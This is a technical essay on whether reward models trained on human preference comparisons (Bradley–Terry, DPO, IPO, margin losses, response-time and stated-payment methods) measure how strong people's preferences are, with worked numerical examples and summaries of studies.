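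Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a case in which such noise arises naturally. A person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies evenly over a range. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average utility is higher by 0.05. The difference in utility is at most 0.83 when they favor the certain payment but can reach 2.31 when they favor the gamble.

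They also prove that if the noise can take any shape, choice frequencies alone never reveal the direction of a preference. Specialists already knew this general result.

If the noise terms for two outputs are independent draws from one distribution, their difference is symmetric, because swapping them only changes its sign. This is why the lopsided Gumbel distribution leads to the symmetric sigmoid. The defense of symmetry fails when the outputs differ in kind. Suppose one answer is fluent but contains a serious error, and the other is plain and correct. Seven readers in ten miss the error and slightly prefer the fluent answer, while the other three notice it and strongly prefer the correct one. A classifier that perfectly predicts how often each answer is picked will still give the fluent one the higher reward.

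### What response times recover

People usually decide faster when the options differ more. Psychologists have found this even when people judge which of two numbers is greater. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to replace assumptions about noise. In their model, a choice takes less time when the person feels a larger difference on that occasion, and the analyst doesn't need to know how much less.

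Suppose people pick A over B with probability p. Let F_A(t) be the share of picks for A that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) the same for B. The data reveal that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, within any time limit, at least as many picks must go to A as to B. This rules out the troublesome kind of noise, in which a minority of picks comes from very large differences, because those picks would be fast.

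Suppose that in 100 readings of the cover letters, a difference of 1 takes eight seconds to judge and a difference of 4 takes two. After five seconds, the tighter letter has no picks and the other letter has 30. The condition fails, so the eventual 70 to 30 majority doesn't establish a preference. (This two-valued noise is a simplification, because the theorem requires noise without gaps between its possible values.) The failure doesn't show that the other letter is better either. With no time limit, the condition requires a majority, so for a single pair it can confirm the majority's choice or leave the preference undetermined, but it can never establish the opposite preference. When the noise is symmetric, the condition always recovers the right direction, even if unrelated delays make the response times less precise.

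Analysts who accept symmetry can also learn about strength from response times. Let v be the average difference in favor of A. In a symmetric distribution centered on v, differences above 2v are as common as differences below zero, which produce the picks for B and make up 1 − p of the total. Picks made at differences above 2v are thus a fraction (1 − p)/p of the picks for A, and they are the fastest ones. The cutoff time for this fastest fraction is the time it takes to judge a difference of 2v, and a shorter cutoff means a stronger preference.

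This works even when the noise scale differs between pairs. For the two pairs with a true difference of 1, where A won 73% and 98% of the time, the relevant picks are the fastest 37% and the fastest 1.8%. Both groups end at the time it takes to judge a difference of 2, and these matching cutoffs show that the preferences are equally strong.

The cutoffs rank preferences by strength but don't give ratios, because the analyst doesn't know how quickly response time falls as differences grow. The cutoffs also depend on that relationship being the same for every pair, which is doubtful when texts take different amounts of time to read.

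If the noise is fully Fechnerian, response times can replace an assumed link. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The analyst calculates 1/(2 × 0.75), which is two-thirds, and finds the time within which that share of B's wins over C occurred. If five-sixths of A's wins over C took no longer than that, A should beat B with probability 0.90 × 5/6, or 75%. The sigmoid also predicts 75%, so any fraction other than five-sixths would be evidence against the sigmoid.

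### Preferences too strong to measure

Even with perfectly equal, symmetric noise, choice frequencies can't show which of two preferences is stronger when both frequencies are 1. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always choose six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing, so their theory implies that one extra cent is worth as much as $5,000. They call this absurd and restrict the theory to sets of options that contain no such pairs, so it isn't enough to avoid asking about them.

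Under the sigmoid, choice frequency never reaches 1, so very large differences can in principle be distinguished. The table lists gaps in units of the noise scale. Its last column gives the number of votes, all for the better output, that a developer needs to reject a gap of that size or smaller at the 5% level.

| Utility gap | Picks for the better output | Picks for the worse output | Unanimous votes needed |
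|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 1 in 21 | 62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 149 | about 450 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,000 | about 66,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 1 in 485 million | about 1.5 billion |

Telling 0.99 from 0.999 takes about 630 votes on the same pair, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. It takes this many because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), other things equal. A comparison at 0.99 therefore carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as one at 0.50.

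Careless votes lower the ceiling on measured strength. If judges pick at random 2% of the time, the better output can't win more than 99% of votes, however much better it is. The logit of its win rate then never exceeds 4.6, and in practice collecting more votes won't separate a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

The choice between the safe and dangerous medical answers is at this ceiling, and so is the choice between the correct and misspelled ones. If we take the frequencies of both choices as equal, Davidson and Marschak's check predicts indifference between the two coin-flip bets from the previous section. But almost anyone would rather risk the misspelled answer than the dangerous one.

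Intermediate options could get around the ceiling. Suppose a developer writes a series of medical answers, each slightly worse than the last, so that judges prefer the better of two neighbors 75% of the time. Each step is worth 1.1 units, so about 18 steps would span a gap of 20, and each would need only a moderate number of votes. But suitable intermediate options may not exist. People always take the larger of two sums of money, so no amount between five and six cents would split their choices. Neighboring drafts of an answer also share most of their text, so their noise cancels and judges may again be nearly unanimous.

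### One label for each pair

This assumes that the developer knows the frequencies, but most preference datasets contain one label per pair. Estimating a frequency of 0.70 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 votes. Even then, the 95% interval for the logit runs from 0.62 to 1.10.

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly may not produce a useful choice frequency. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered people the same pairs of bets several times. The bets in each pair had equal expected payoffs, so people should have wavered, but they almost always repeated their first choice. Nearly every estimated frequency would have been 0 or 1. People's remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier choices, although the experimenters had reversed the order of the bets and inserted other choices in between. In the main experiment, each of 17 students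 made 319 choices without seeing any pair twice. Davidson and Marschak tested the theory's predictions about sets of three related choices instead of estimating a frequency for each pair.

Asking many judges once each avoids the memory problem, but the noise then includes lasting differences between people, and the size of those differences varies from pair to pair. In the earlier example, the spelling correction and the long database answer each had an average advantage of 1 unit, but the spelling correction won nearly every vote while the database answer won 55%.

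A developer can also reply that the classifier doesn't need repeated votes on any one pair. It learns from thousands of similar pairs, so one label on each can be enough for a good estimate of the frequency they share. This works if the pairs that look alike to the classifier also have similar frequencies. Suppose it can't tell 1,000 pairs of cover letters apart, and judges pick the tighter letter in 700 of them. If it reports the pooled frequency accurately, as the fourth premise requires, it will give every pair a probability of 0.70. It would assign the same probability whether judges split 70 to 30 on every pair or unanimously chose the tighter letter in 700 pairs and the other letter in 300.

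## Strength asked for directly, compared with strength inferred from choices

One way to check whether score gaps measure strength is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum did this after proving that choices alone can't always identify the best model. In the proof, two developers label every pair of answers identically but prefer different models, for example because one cares more about medical safety and the other about spelling. An algorithm given only the labels must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they like less.

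The theorem assumes each label reports, without noise, which answer the developer prefers. If the picks were noisy in the way the argument from choice frequency requires, the developer who cares little about spelling would sometimes pick the misspelled answer, and the pick rates would reveal the difference in priorities. So the theorem applies only when labels lack informative noise, and it doesn't refute that argument.

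Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a reward representing preferences over models must use the same unit for every prompt, though its zero point can differ between prompts. They use money as the common unit.

### What people say they would pay

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers hired through Upwork, gave more than 25,000 judgments. For each prompt, they picked the better of two responses and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some items, they instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than picking. In a pair with a high value of 6.34, the better response explained common data structures and the worse one was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately,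 but one was more formal and informative.

To compare these amounts with inferred strength, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the picks alone, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO's implied reward for an output is β times the increase in the output's log-probability over the reference model. DPO fits the gaps between these rewards to the picks with the Bradley–Terry formula. On held-out pairs, the reward gaps from the model trained on amounts predicted the stated amounts with a 55.92% lower mean squared error than the gaps from the model trained on picks.

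The amounts evidently contain information that the Bradley–Terry fit misses, but the comparison favors the model trained on them, which learned from the same five people whose amounts it had to predict. Squared error also tends to be lower for predictions near zero when the amounts are hard to predict, and only the model trained on amounts was trained to minimize it. A correlation would have shown whether the gaps inferred from picks at least ranked the preferences correctly by strength.

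Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and they take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of a single pair and doesn't restrict how strength varies from one pair to the next.

The payments were hypothetical, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing research in which real and hypothetical payments didn't differ greatly. On a small set of shared items, the labelers' answers matched about 67% of the time. Their bonuses depended on such matches, so they had a reason to guess what others would answer.

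In a more direct test, labelers compared whole models. Whitfill and Slocum made this feasible by using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, and each training method set the mix of the two. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO puts more weight on the model whose answers are picked on more prompts, while training on amounts puts more weight on the model with the larger total payment. The model that labelers preferred received more weight in 90.3% of 401 cases with amounts and 83.3% with picks.

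The two methods disagreed in only 48 of these cases. In those, training on amounts was correct 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeler has no preference. So counting wins is usually good enough, but the amounts matter when one important prompt outweighs two minor ones. The advantage of training on amounts may be overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that had looked promising.

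The evidence from full training runs is less clear. The table gives results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Trained on picks | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
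| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts improved results on important pairs and worsened them on matters of style, which is the trade-off it should make. But both models ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, and the Arena-Hard gain is a difference between two very low win rates, reported without error margins. The results also depend heavily on β. Across three values of β, the model trained on amounts ranked between 34% and 65% of pairs correctly, although it beat DPO on the payment-weighted measure at all three.

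When a reward model supplied exact strengths in a simulation, the gain was much larger. Training on these strengths raised the average true reward 50% above DPO's, and 2,000 steps of this training worked better than 14,000 steps of DPO. Accurate measures of strength would therefore be valuable, but the simulation doesn't show that people can provide them.

### Ranking comparisons instead of pricing them

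ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, requires less information than a price. It needs only a signal that orders comparisons from strong to weak, and that order has to be meaningful only within a group. Response times, for example, are more comparable within each annotator's work than across annotators, because one annotator may answer everything quickly and another slowly.

ResponseRank defines the strength of a comparison as the reward gap between its chosen and rejected outputs. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons by the signal and places an anchor with a fixed strength of 0 at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Plackett–Luce fills the ranking from the top, choosing each entry from those that remain with probability proportional to e raised to its strength.

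Suppose a group contains the president pair, with a gap of 2.94, and the letter pair, with a gap of 0.85. The exponentials are 19 and 2.3, and the anchor's is 1. The probability of ranking the president pair first, the letter pair second and the anchor last is

$$\frac{19}{19+2.3+1}\times\frac{2.3}{2.3+1}\approx 0.60$$

The probability of ranking the letter pair first and the president pair second is only 0.10, so the loss is high if the signal puts the letter pair first. Training then widens the gap for the letter pair relative to the president pair. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

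To test whether a model has learned strength, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation. For randomly drawn pairs of items, it is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference:

$$\mathrm{PDC}=\mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(x)-u(x')|,\;|\hat u(x)-\hat u(x')|\big)$$

Here u is the true utility and û is the predicted utility. A value of 1 means the predicted sizes have a perfect positive correlation with the true ones, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

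Calibration error, which Kaufmann and colleagues define here as the average distance between predicted and true choice probabilities, can rise while the PDC stays the same. If a model doubles every true gap, its probabilities become too extreme and its calibration gets worse, but the relative strengths are unchanged and the PDC is still 1. Reversing the direction of some predictions also raises calibration error without changing the PDC, which ignores signs. A model can therefore have a high PDC and still prefer the wrong items, so the PDC has to be used alongside accuracy.

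In simulations with known utilities, each model learned from 50 comparisons between items with 20 attributes. The simulated judges always picked the better item and answered faster when the difference was larger, though overall speed varied from group to group. The PDC was 0.67 for ResponseRank, 0.53 for Bradley–Terry, and 0.27 for ResponseRank with shuffled response times.

The Bradley–Terry result may be surprising, since noiseless choices provide no frequencies from which to infer strength. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to give similar items similar utilities, so fitting many choices at once also constrains the distances between those utilities. A classifier can therefore learn something about strength even when it can't be inferred from choice frequencies.

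But the simulation paired items at random, while preference datasets compare only answers to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a program. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns this kind of missing comparison.

### Why agreement helped more than stated strength

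Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference as clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. The reward models learned from one randomly chosen label per pair, plus a ranking based on one of the signals. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better response on new material.

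| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | – |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% | +3.0 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2% | +0.6, not significant |
| Random order | 47.7% | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2% | −5.4 |

Response time did no better than a random order. MultiPref's annotators also rated several qualities and explained their choices, so the recorded time covers much more than the decision. For a typical annotator, time correlated 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement.

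Agreement gave the best results even though it isn't the same as intensity. This is partly because the agreement score includes stated strength. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for one response from the votes for the other, and divides by four. If all four annotators slightly prefer the same response, the score is 0.5. If three clearly prefer one response and the fourth clearly prefers the other, it is also 0.5, so the score mixes intensity with agreement. Averaging four people's ratings also makes the score less noisy than a single person's rating.

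Agreement also has more levels than stated strength. With only two levels of stated strength, ResponseRank couldn't rank a third of the comparisons against any other, while rankings based on agreement averaged between four and five comparisons. The extra levels don't fully explain agreement's better results, because it still beat Bradley–Terry when Kaufmann and colleagues limited rankings to two comparisons.

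Agreement also indicates which labels to trust. A randomly chosen label contradicts the majority a quarter of the time when annotators split three to one, and never when they are unanimous. RewardBench 2 counts correct picks, so a model can score higher by using this information without learning anything about intensity. But when Kaufmann and colleagues gave a Bradley–Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities, its score rose by only 0.5 points, which wasn't significant. The gain seems to depend on combining the votes with a loss that uses only their order.

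None of these results shows that the reward models learned how strong people's preferences were. Nobody knows the true utilities for MultiPref, so the exact PDC can't be calculated. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting the utilities of a Bradley–Terry model trained on a full dataset when evaluating models trained on parts of it. This works only if choice frequencies measure preference strength.

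### Putting stated strength into the loss

Some developers ask annotators to grade each preference, for example from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better, and use the grade as a margin m in the loss:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})-m\big)$$

A larger margin keeps the loss high until the reward gap is wider. Meta used graded preferences to set the margin for Llama 2 in 2023. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's finding that margins improved accuracy, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart.

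Adding a margin to the loss changes what the reward gap means. Suppose the judges who split 55 to 45 in favor of the long database answer all grade their preference 3. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at 1.55, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.83. This matches neither the agreement rate of 0.55 nor the average signed grade, which is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3, or 0.3. Whitfill and Slocum's squared-error loss would give a gap of 0.3. With a margin loss, strong preferences on both sides produce a large gap in favor of the majority's answer.

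*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different loss, which came with HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2025 dataset of graded comparisons. This loss multiplies the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by the grade, as if stronger preferences appeared in the data more often. For the database pair, the best gap is still 0.20, because the grade multiplies the votes on both sides equally. The grades matter when the model can't fit all pairs at once, because it then prioritizes the strong preferences. But they don't require one gap to be three times as large as another. If all judges pick the safe medical answer and the correct spelling, the loss pushes both gaps upward without limit.

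A grade can also have more than one meaning. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow the noise in judgments to differ between prompts and consider two ways to use the grades. A grade of 3 could mean a gap of more than 3 units of reward, or a gap of more than 3 times the noise on that prompt. If the noise scale is 2, training should aim for a gap above 3 under the first meaning and above 6 under the second. Most prompts in their training data have a single pair of responses, which isn't enough to identify the prompt's noise scale, so they estimate it from features of the prompts. They warn that the estimate may also reflect other errors in the models that produce it.

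Their most successful method used margins in units of reward. On HelpSteer3, a later dataset with graded preferences, a reward model scored the method's responses higher than DPO's 68% of the time on one set of 400 prompts and 65% of the time on another set of 800. On AlpacaEval, the method's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. The method also adjusts for noise and response length, so these results don't show how much the grades contributed.

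Chittepu and colleagues doubt that people use numerical scales consistently, because annotators who agree on the better response may still give different scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, the kind of judgment Suppes and Winet started from. If an annotator judges that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training uses the model's current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so these judgments supply the comparisons between prompts that ordinary labels lack.

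They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, and treated differences in score as the true strengths. One version of the method used every preference equally often as the stronger of two. It predicted about 8 percentage points more picks correctly than the best of the alternatives, which included a version of DPO given the true strengths as margins. Another version drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences came up more often as the stronger one. It predicted fewer picks correctly, but its gaps correlated better with the true strengths. A more accurate preference classifier can therefore be a worse measure of strength, at least by this standard. The more accurate version did better on weak preferences but worse on strong ones.

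Labels on single responses can also help make scores comparable across prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size. These labels restrict a response's rating to part of the scale. Within that part, training still pushes the ratings of chosen and rejected responses apart, so no annotator stated the exact distance between two ratings.

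### Strength taken from the reward model itself

Grades cost money to collect, so some methods take their margins from a model trained on ordinary choices. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and defined a pair's "preference strength" as the average gap between the rewards for its chosen and rejected responses. They then used this strength to train a new reward model, either as a margin or, after applying the sigmoid, as a target probability.

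With a target probability of this kind, loss is lowest when the new model's gap equals the old average, so the new gap can't be evidence that the old one measured strength. Averaging ten models reduces the randomness of training, but all ten learned from the same labels, and any mistake they share remains. If the labels contain no information about trade-offs between prompts, no calculation based on them can add it. Whitfill and Slocum make this objection to earlier methods that inferred strength from a reward model trained on choices.

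Wang and colleagues checked their measure against labels from GPT-4. They sorted validation pairs by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4's choice matched the original human label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% in the group with gaps closest to zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. The gaps therefore predict well whether a second judge will confirm a label, which makes them useful for finding mistakes, such as a pair in which the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over a page of sound advice on studying for a test. But GPT-4 only chose the better response in each pair, so the check can't distinguish strong preferences from slight ones that nearly everyone shares.

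Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a different internal quantity in *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing chatbots. Their margin is the log-probability of the model generating the chosen response, minus the log-probability of it generating the rejected one. They describe this as the model's confidence in the pair. The margin sums over tokens, so a rejected response can raise it just by being longer. The method adds the margin to the reward gap and uses the total to select unlabelled pairs for further training, so the model's confidence affects which data it learns from next. ChARM ranked preferences 13% better than a Bradley–Terry model, which supports its use for predicting choices. Fang and colleagues don't compare the margins with how strong people said their preferences were.

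Pairs may also have large gaps because they are easy to classify, as one experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests. They divided the training pairs into ten groups by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each. With the largest-gap group, the training loss fell faster than with the others, but the validation loss rose and the resulting model wasn't the most accurate.

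## Confidence as a measure of how easily two classes are told apart

A classifier's confidence depends on how well the features available to it separate winning answers from losing ones. Suppose the worse answer in one pair misspells a word, and the worse answer in another gives a wrong dose. Doctors might be unanimous about both pairs, while a classifier gives the better answer a 0.99 chance of winning in the spelling pair and only 0.60 in the dose pair, even though the wrong dose matters far more. This can happen even if nothing went wrong in training, because a wrong dose consists of ordinary words and numbers and is therefore harder to detect than a misspelling.

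### What an ideal classifier reports

Suppose half the outputs in a dataset carry the label "good" and half the label "bad". Let p(x|good) be the density of outputs with features x among the good ones, and p(x|bad) their density among the bad ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an output with features x is good:

$$P(\text{good}\,|\,x)=\frac{p(x|\text{good})}{p(x|\text{good})+p(x|\text{bad})}$$

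When the two classes are equal in size, the odds are p(x|good)/p(x|bad), so the logit is the logarithm of a density ratio. If good outputs outnumber bad ones by three to one, every logit rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula also covers comparisons, where x describes an ordered pair, "good" means the first output won, and shuffling the order makes the two classes equal in size.

A confidence of 0.95 thus means that such features are 19 times as common in one class as in the other. The ratio contains no term for how much better the good outputs are. Even when the feature is utility itself, which should favor reading confidence as strength, the two can come apart. Take several writing tasks in which good outputs are better than bad ones by 1 unit on average. Within each class, utility follows a normal curve with standard deviation s. The logit for an output with utility x is

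$$\ln\frac{p(x|\text{good})}{p(x|\text{bad})}=\frac{x-m}{s^2}$$

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. An average good output lies half a unit above m, so its logit is 1/(2s²).

| Spread within each class (s) | Average advantage of good outputs | Logit of an average good output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.77 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.41 | 1 | 2.97 | 0.95 |
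| 0.25 | 1 | 8.00 | 0.9997 |

The spread in this example comes from variety among the outputs, not from the inconsistent judgments that random utility models describe, so it would remain even if the judges were perfectly consistent. Within one task, the logit rises linearly with utility, so a developer could safely compare two outputs by their logits. The slope changes between tasks, and the same improvement in utility adds 3.5 times as much to the logit when s is 0.41 as when it is 0.77.

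Confidence also grows with the number of clues. If ten independent features are each twice as common in good outputs as in bad ones, an output with all ten has odds of 1,024 to 1 of being good, or a confidence of 0.999. A long response contains more clues than a short one, so a classifier can be more confident about it even if less is at stake.

### Labels that a classifier can separate completely

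A classifier is trained on a finite set of examples, which can be easy to separate even when the two classes have identical densities. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves this for samples from continuous distributions. With probability 1, two finite samples have no point in common, even if they come from the same distribution. In that case an ideal classifier would output 0.5 everywhere, but a flexible one can learn to output 1 on the first sample and 0 on the second. Two collections of long essays also rarely share a text, so a large enough model can memorize which collection each essay came from.

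Preference training meets this problem in its simplest form when each pair has one label. The cross-entropy loss, −ln σ(g) for a reward gap g, is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. No finite gap minimizes it. Something other than the label has to stop the gap from growing, such as a penalty on its size:

$$-\ln\sigma(g)+\frac{\lambda}{2}g^2$$

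The minimum lies where σ(−g) = λg. One label for the better answer, with four settings of λ, gives four different results.

| Penalty weight λ | Gap at the minimum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |

With a KL weight of β = 1, the gap multiplies the policy's odds of the preferred answer by 5 when λ = 0.1 and by 29 when λ = 0.01, even though the judge's preference is the same in both cases.

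Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose the gap starts at zero, the two answers differ by 1 in a single feature, and gradient descent runs with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty. The gap is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000, so confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99 to 0.999. Every tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the gap.

Statisticians have known about the general problem for decades. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, distinguished datasets by their geometry. As Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, finite best-fitting weights exist if and only if the classes overlap, meaning that every linear rule gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. There is no finite solution if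 some rule gets every example right, or if some rule makes no mistakes but leaves some examples exactly on the boundary, a case called quasi-complete separation.

Software may report coefficients even when no estimate exists. UCLA's help page *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic regression* fits a logistic regression to eight points in which one variable is at most 3 in the first class and at least 5 in the second. SAS prints a warning that no estimate exists, then prints the coefficients from its last iteration. A reward model trained for a fixed number of steps also produces scores, usually without such a warning.

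A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each item has finite maximum likelihood estimates if and only if the items can't be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. L. R. Ford found this condition in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates it. Two answers with one label always fail it, because the chosen answer can be one group and the rejected answer the other. One InstructGPT labeler's ranking of nine answers fails it too. Its 36 pairs are all consistent with one another, so the fitted probability that the higher-ranked answer wins is 1 for every pair, for neighbors in the ranking as well as for the best and the worst. If no chain of wins connects two items in either direction, Butler and Whelan call the fitted probability arbitrary. Without shared features, this applies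 to the Ramaphosa answer and a cover letter.

### What remains when the gaps diverge

Reward models do share features between items, and their gaps can keep stable proportions even while they grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out those proportions for linear classifiers. On separable data, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

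$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\text{a remainder that grows much more slowly}$$

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For comparisons, the margin is the reward gap in favor of the chosen output. The length of w(t) grows to infinity, but its direction converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the direction is the meaningful object.

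The direction need not preserve the relative strength of preferences. Suppose a reward model has one feature for spelling and another for medical safety, and each training pair differs in only one of them. If the better answer wins every time, the shortest vector gives both kinds of pair a margin of exactly 1. With enough training, the ratio of the two reward gaps approaches 1, however important spelling and safety are relative to each other. The distance from the final direction typically shrinks very slowly, like 1/ln t, so when training stops in practice, the ratio may still reflect the starting weights and how often each kind of pair appeared.

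A classifier can become more confident and more accurate at the same time. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the size of the weights doubled and the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier became more confident in its remaining mistakes. They recommend using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. That advice suits a classifier whose users want only the predicted label, but a developer who uses the confidence as a reward would get a different reward at each stopping point.

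### Why a KL penalty may not contain the gap

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty stops constraining the policy when preferences are deterministic. If A always beats B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy depends exponentially on this gap, so it gives B zero probability for every finite penalty weight β.

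The observed preference can be deterministic when the true one isn't. If judges would pick A 80% of the time, three votes all go to A with probability 0.51, and a single vote always makes the observed preference deterministic.

Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for DPO than for RLHF with a separate reward model. In practice the reward model underfits its labels, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection. But the size of those finite gaps depends on choices such as λ and the stopping time, so it has no particular connection to preference strength.

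Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logit with the win probability. Each output's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The loss for a labelled pair is

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{rejected})}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected})}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

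If two answers start out equally likely and A always wins, IPO gives A a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO pushes A's probability toward 1 at both settings. Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three possible actions, not in language models. When one action won both its comparisons, DPO converged to always choosing it at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy if β was large.

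IPO controls the gap but doesn't measure strength, because its target, 1/(2β), is the same for every label. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that, with linear features, IPO reduces to a linear regression in which every label has this target value. The spelling correction and the medical correction would both have the same target. If a pair has many votes and the policy can fit it separately, the fitted value is (p − ½)/β, where p is the share of votes for the first answer, so it still describes agreement.

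The fitted values can also depend on which other answers were used in the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the best IPO policy as an explicit function of the win probabilities, the reference policy and the way comparisons are sampled. Suppose A always beats B, and the comparison responses are half A and half B. A's reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, a gap of 0.5. If 80% of the comparison responses are instead a third answer that always loses to both, and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.85. The gap shrinks to 0.1 even though A still always beats B.

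*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the further objection that IPO's loss constrains the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not each probability by itself. Both probabilities can fall together while an output missing from the data becomes more likely, so a finite gap doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference model.

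### Discriminators that leave nothing to learn from

A classifier can become too good to train against, a problem well studied in image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator then changes its images to raise the discriminator's estimate that they are real. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the density-ratio formula, with real and generated images as the two classes. They prove that a perfect discriminator exists if the two kinds of image occupy separate regions, or thin surfaces that barely intersect. This discriminator outputs 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and its output is constant around almost all of them, so a small improvement to a generated image almost never changes its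 score.

For discriminators close to this perfect one, Arjovsky and Bottou bound the size of the gradient that reaches the generator by

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where ε is the discriminator's distance from perfection and M limits how sharply the images respond to the generator's parameters. As ε goes to zero, so does the gradient. To test this, they trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its error quickly approached zero, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were remarkably good. In the most extreme case, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

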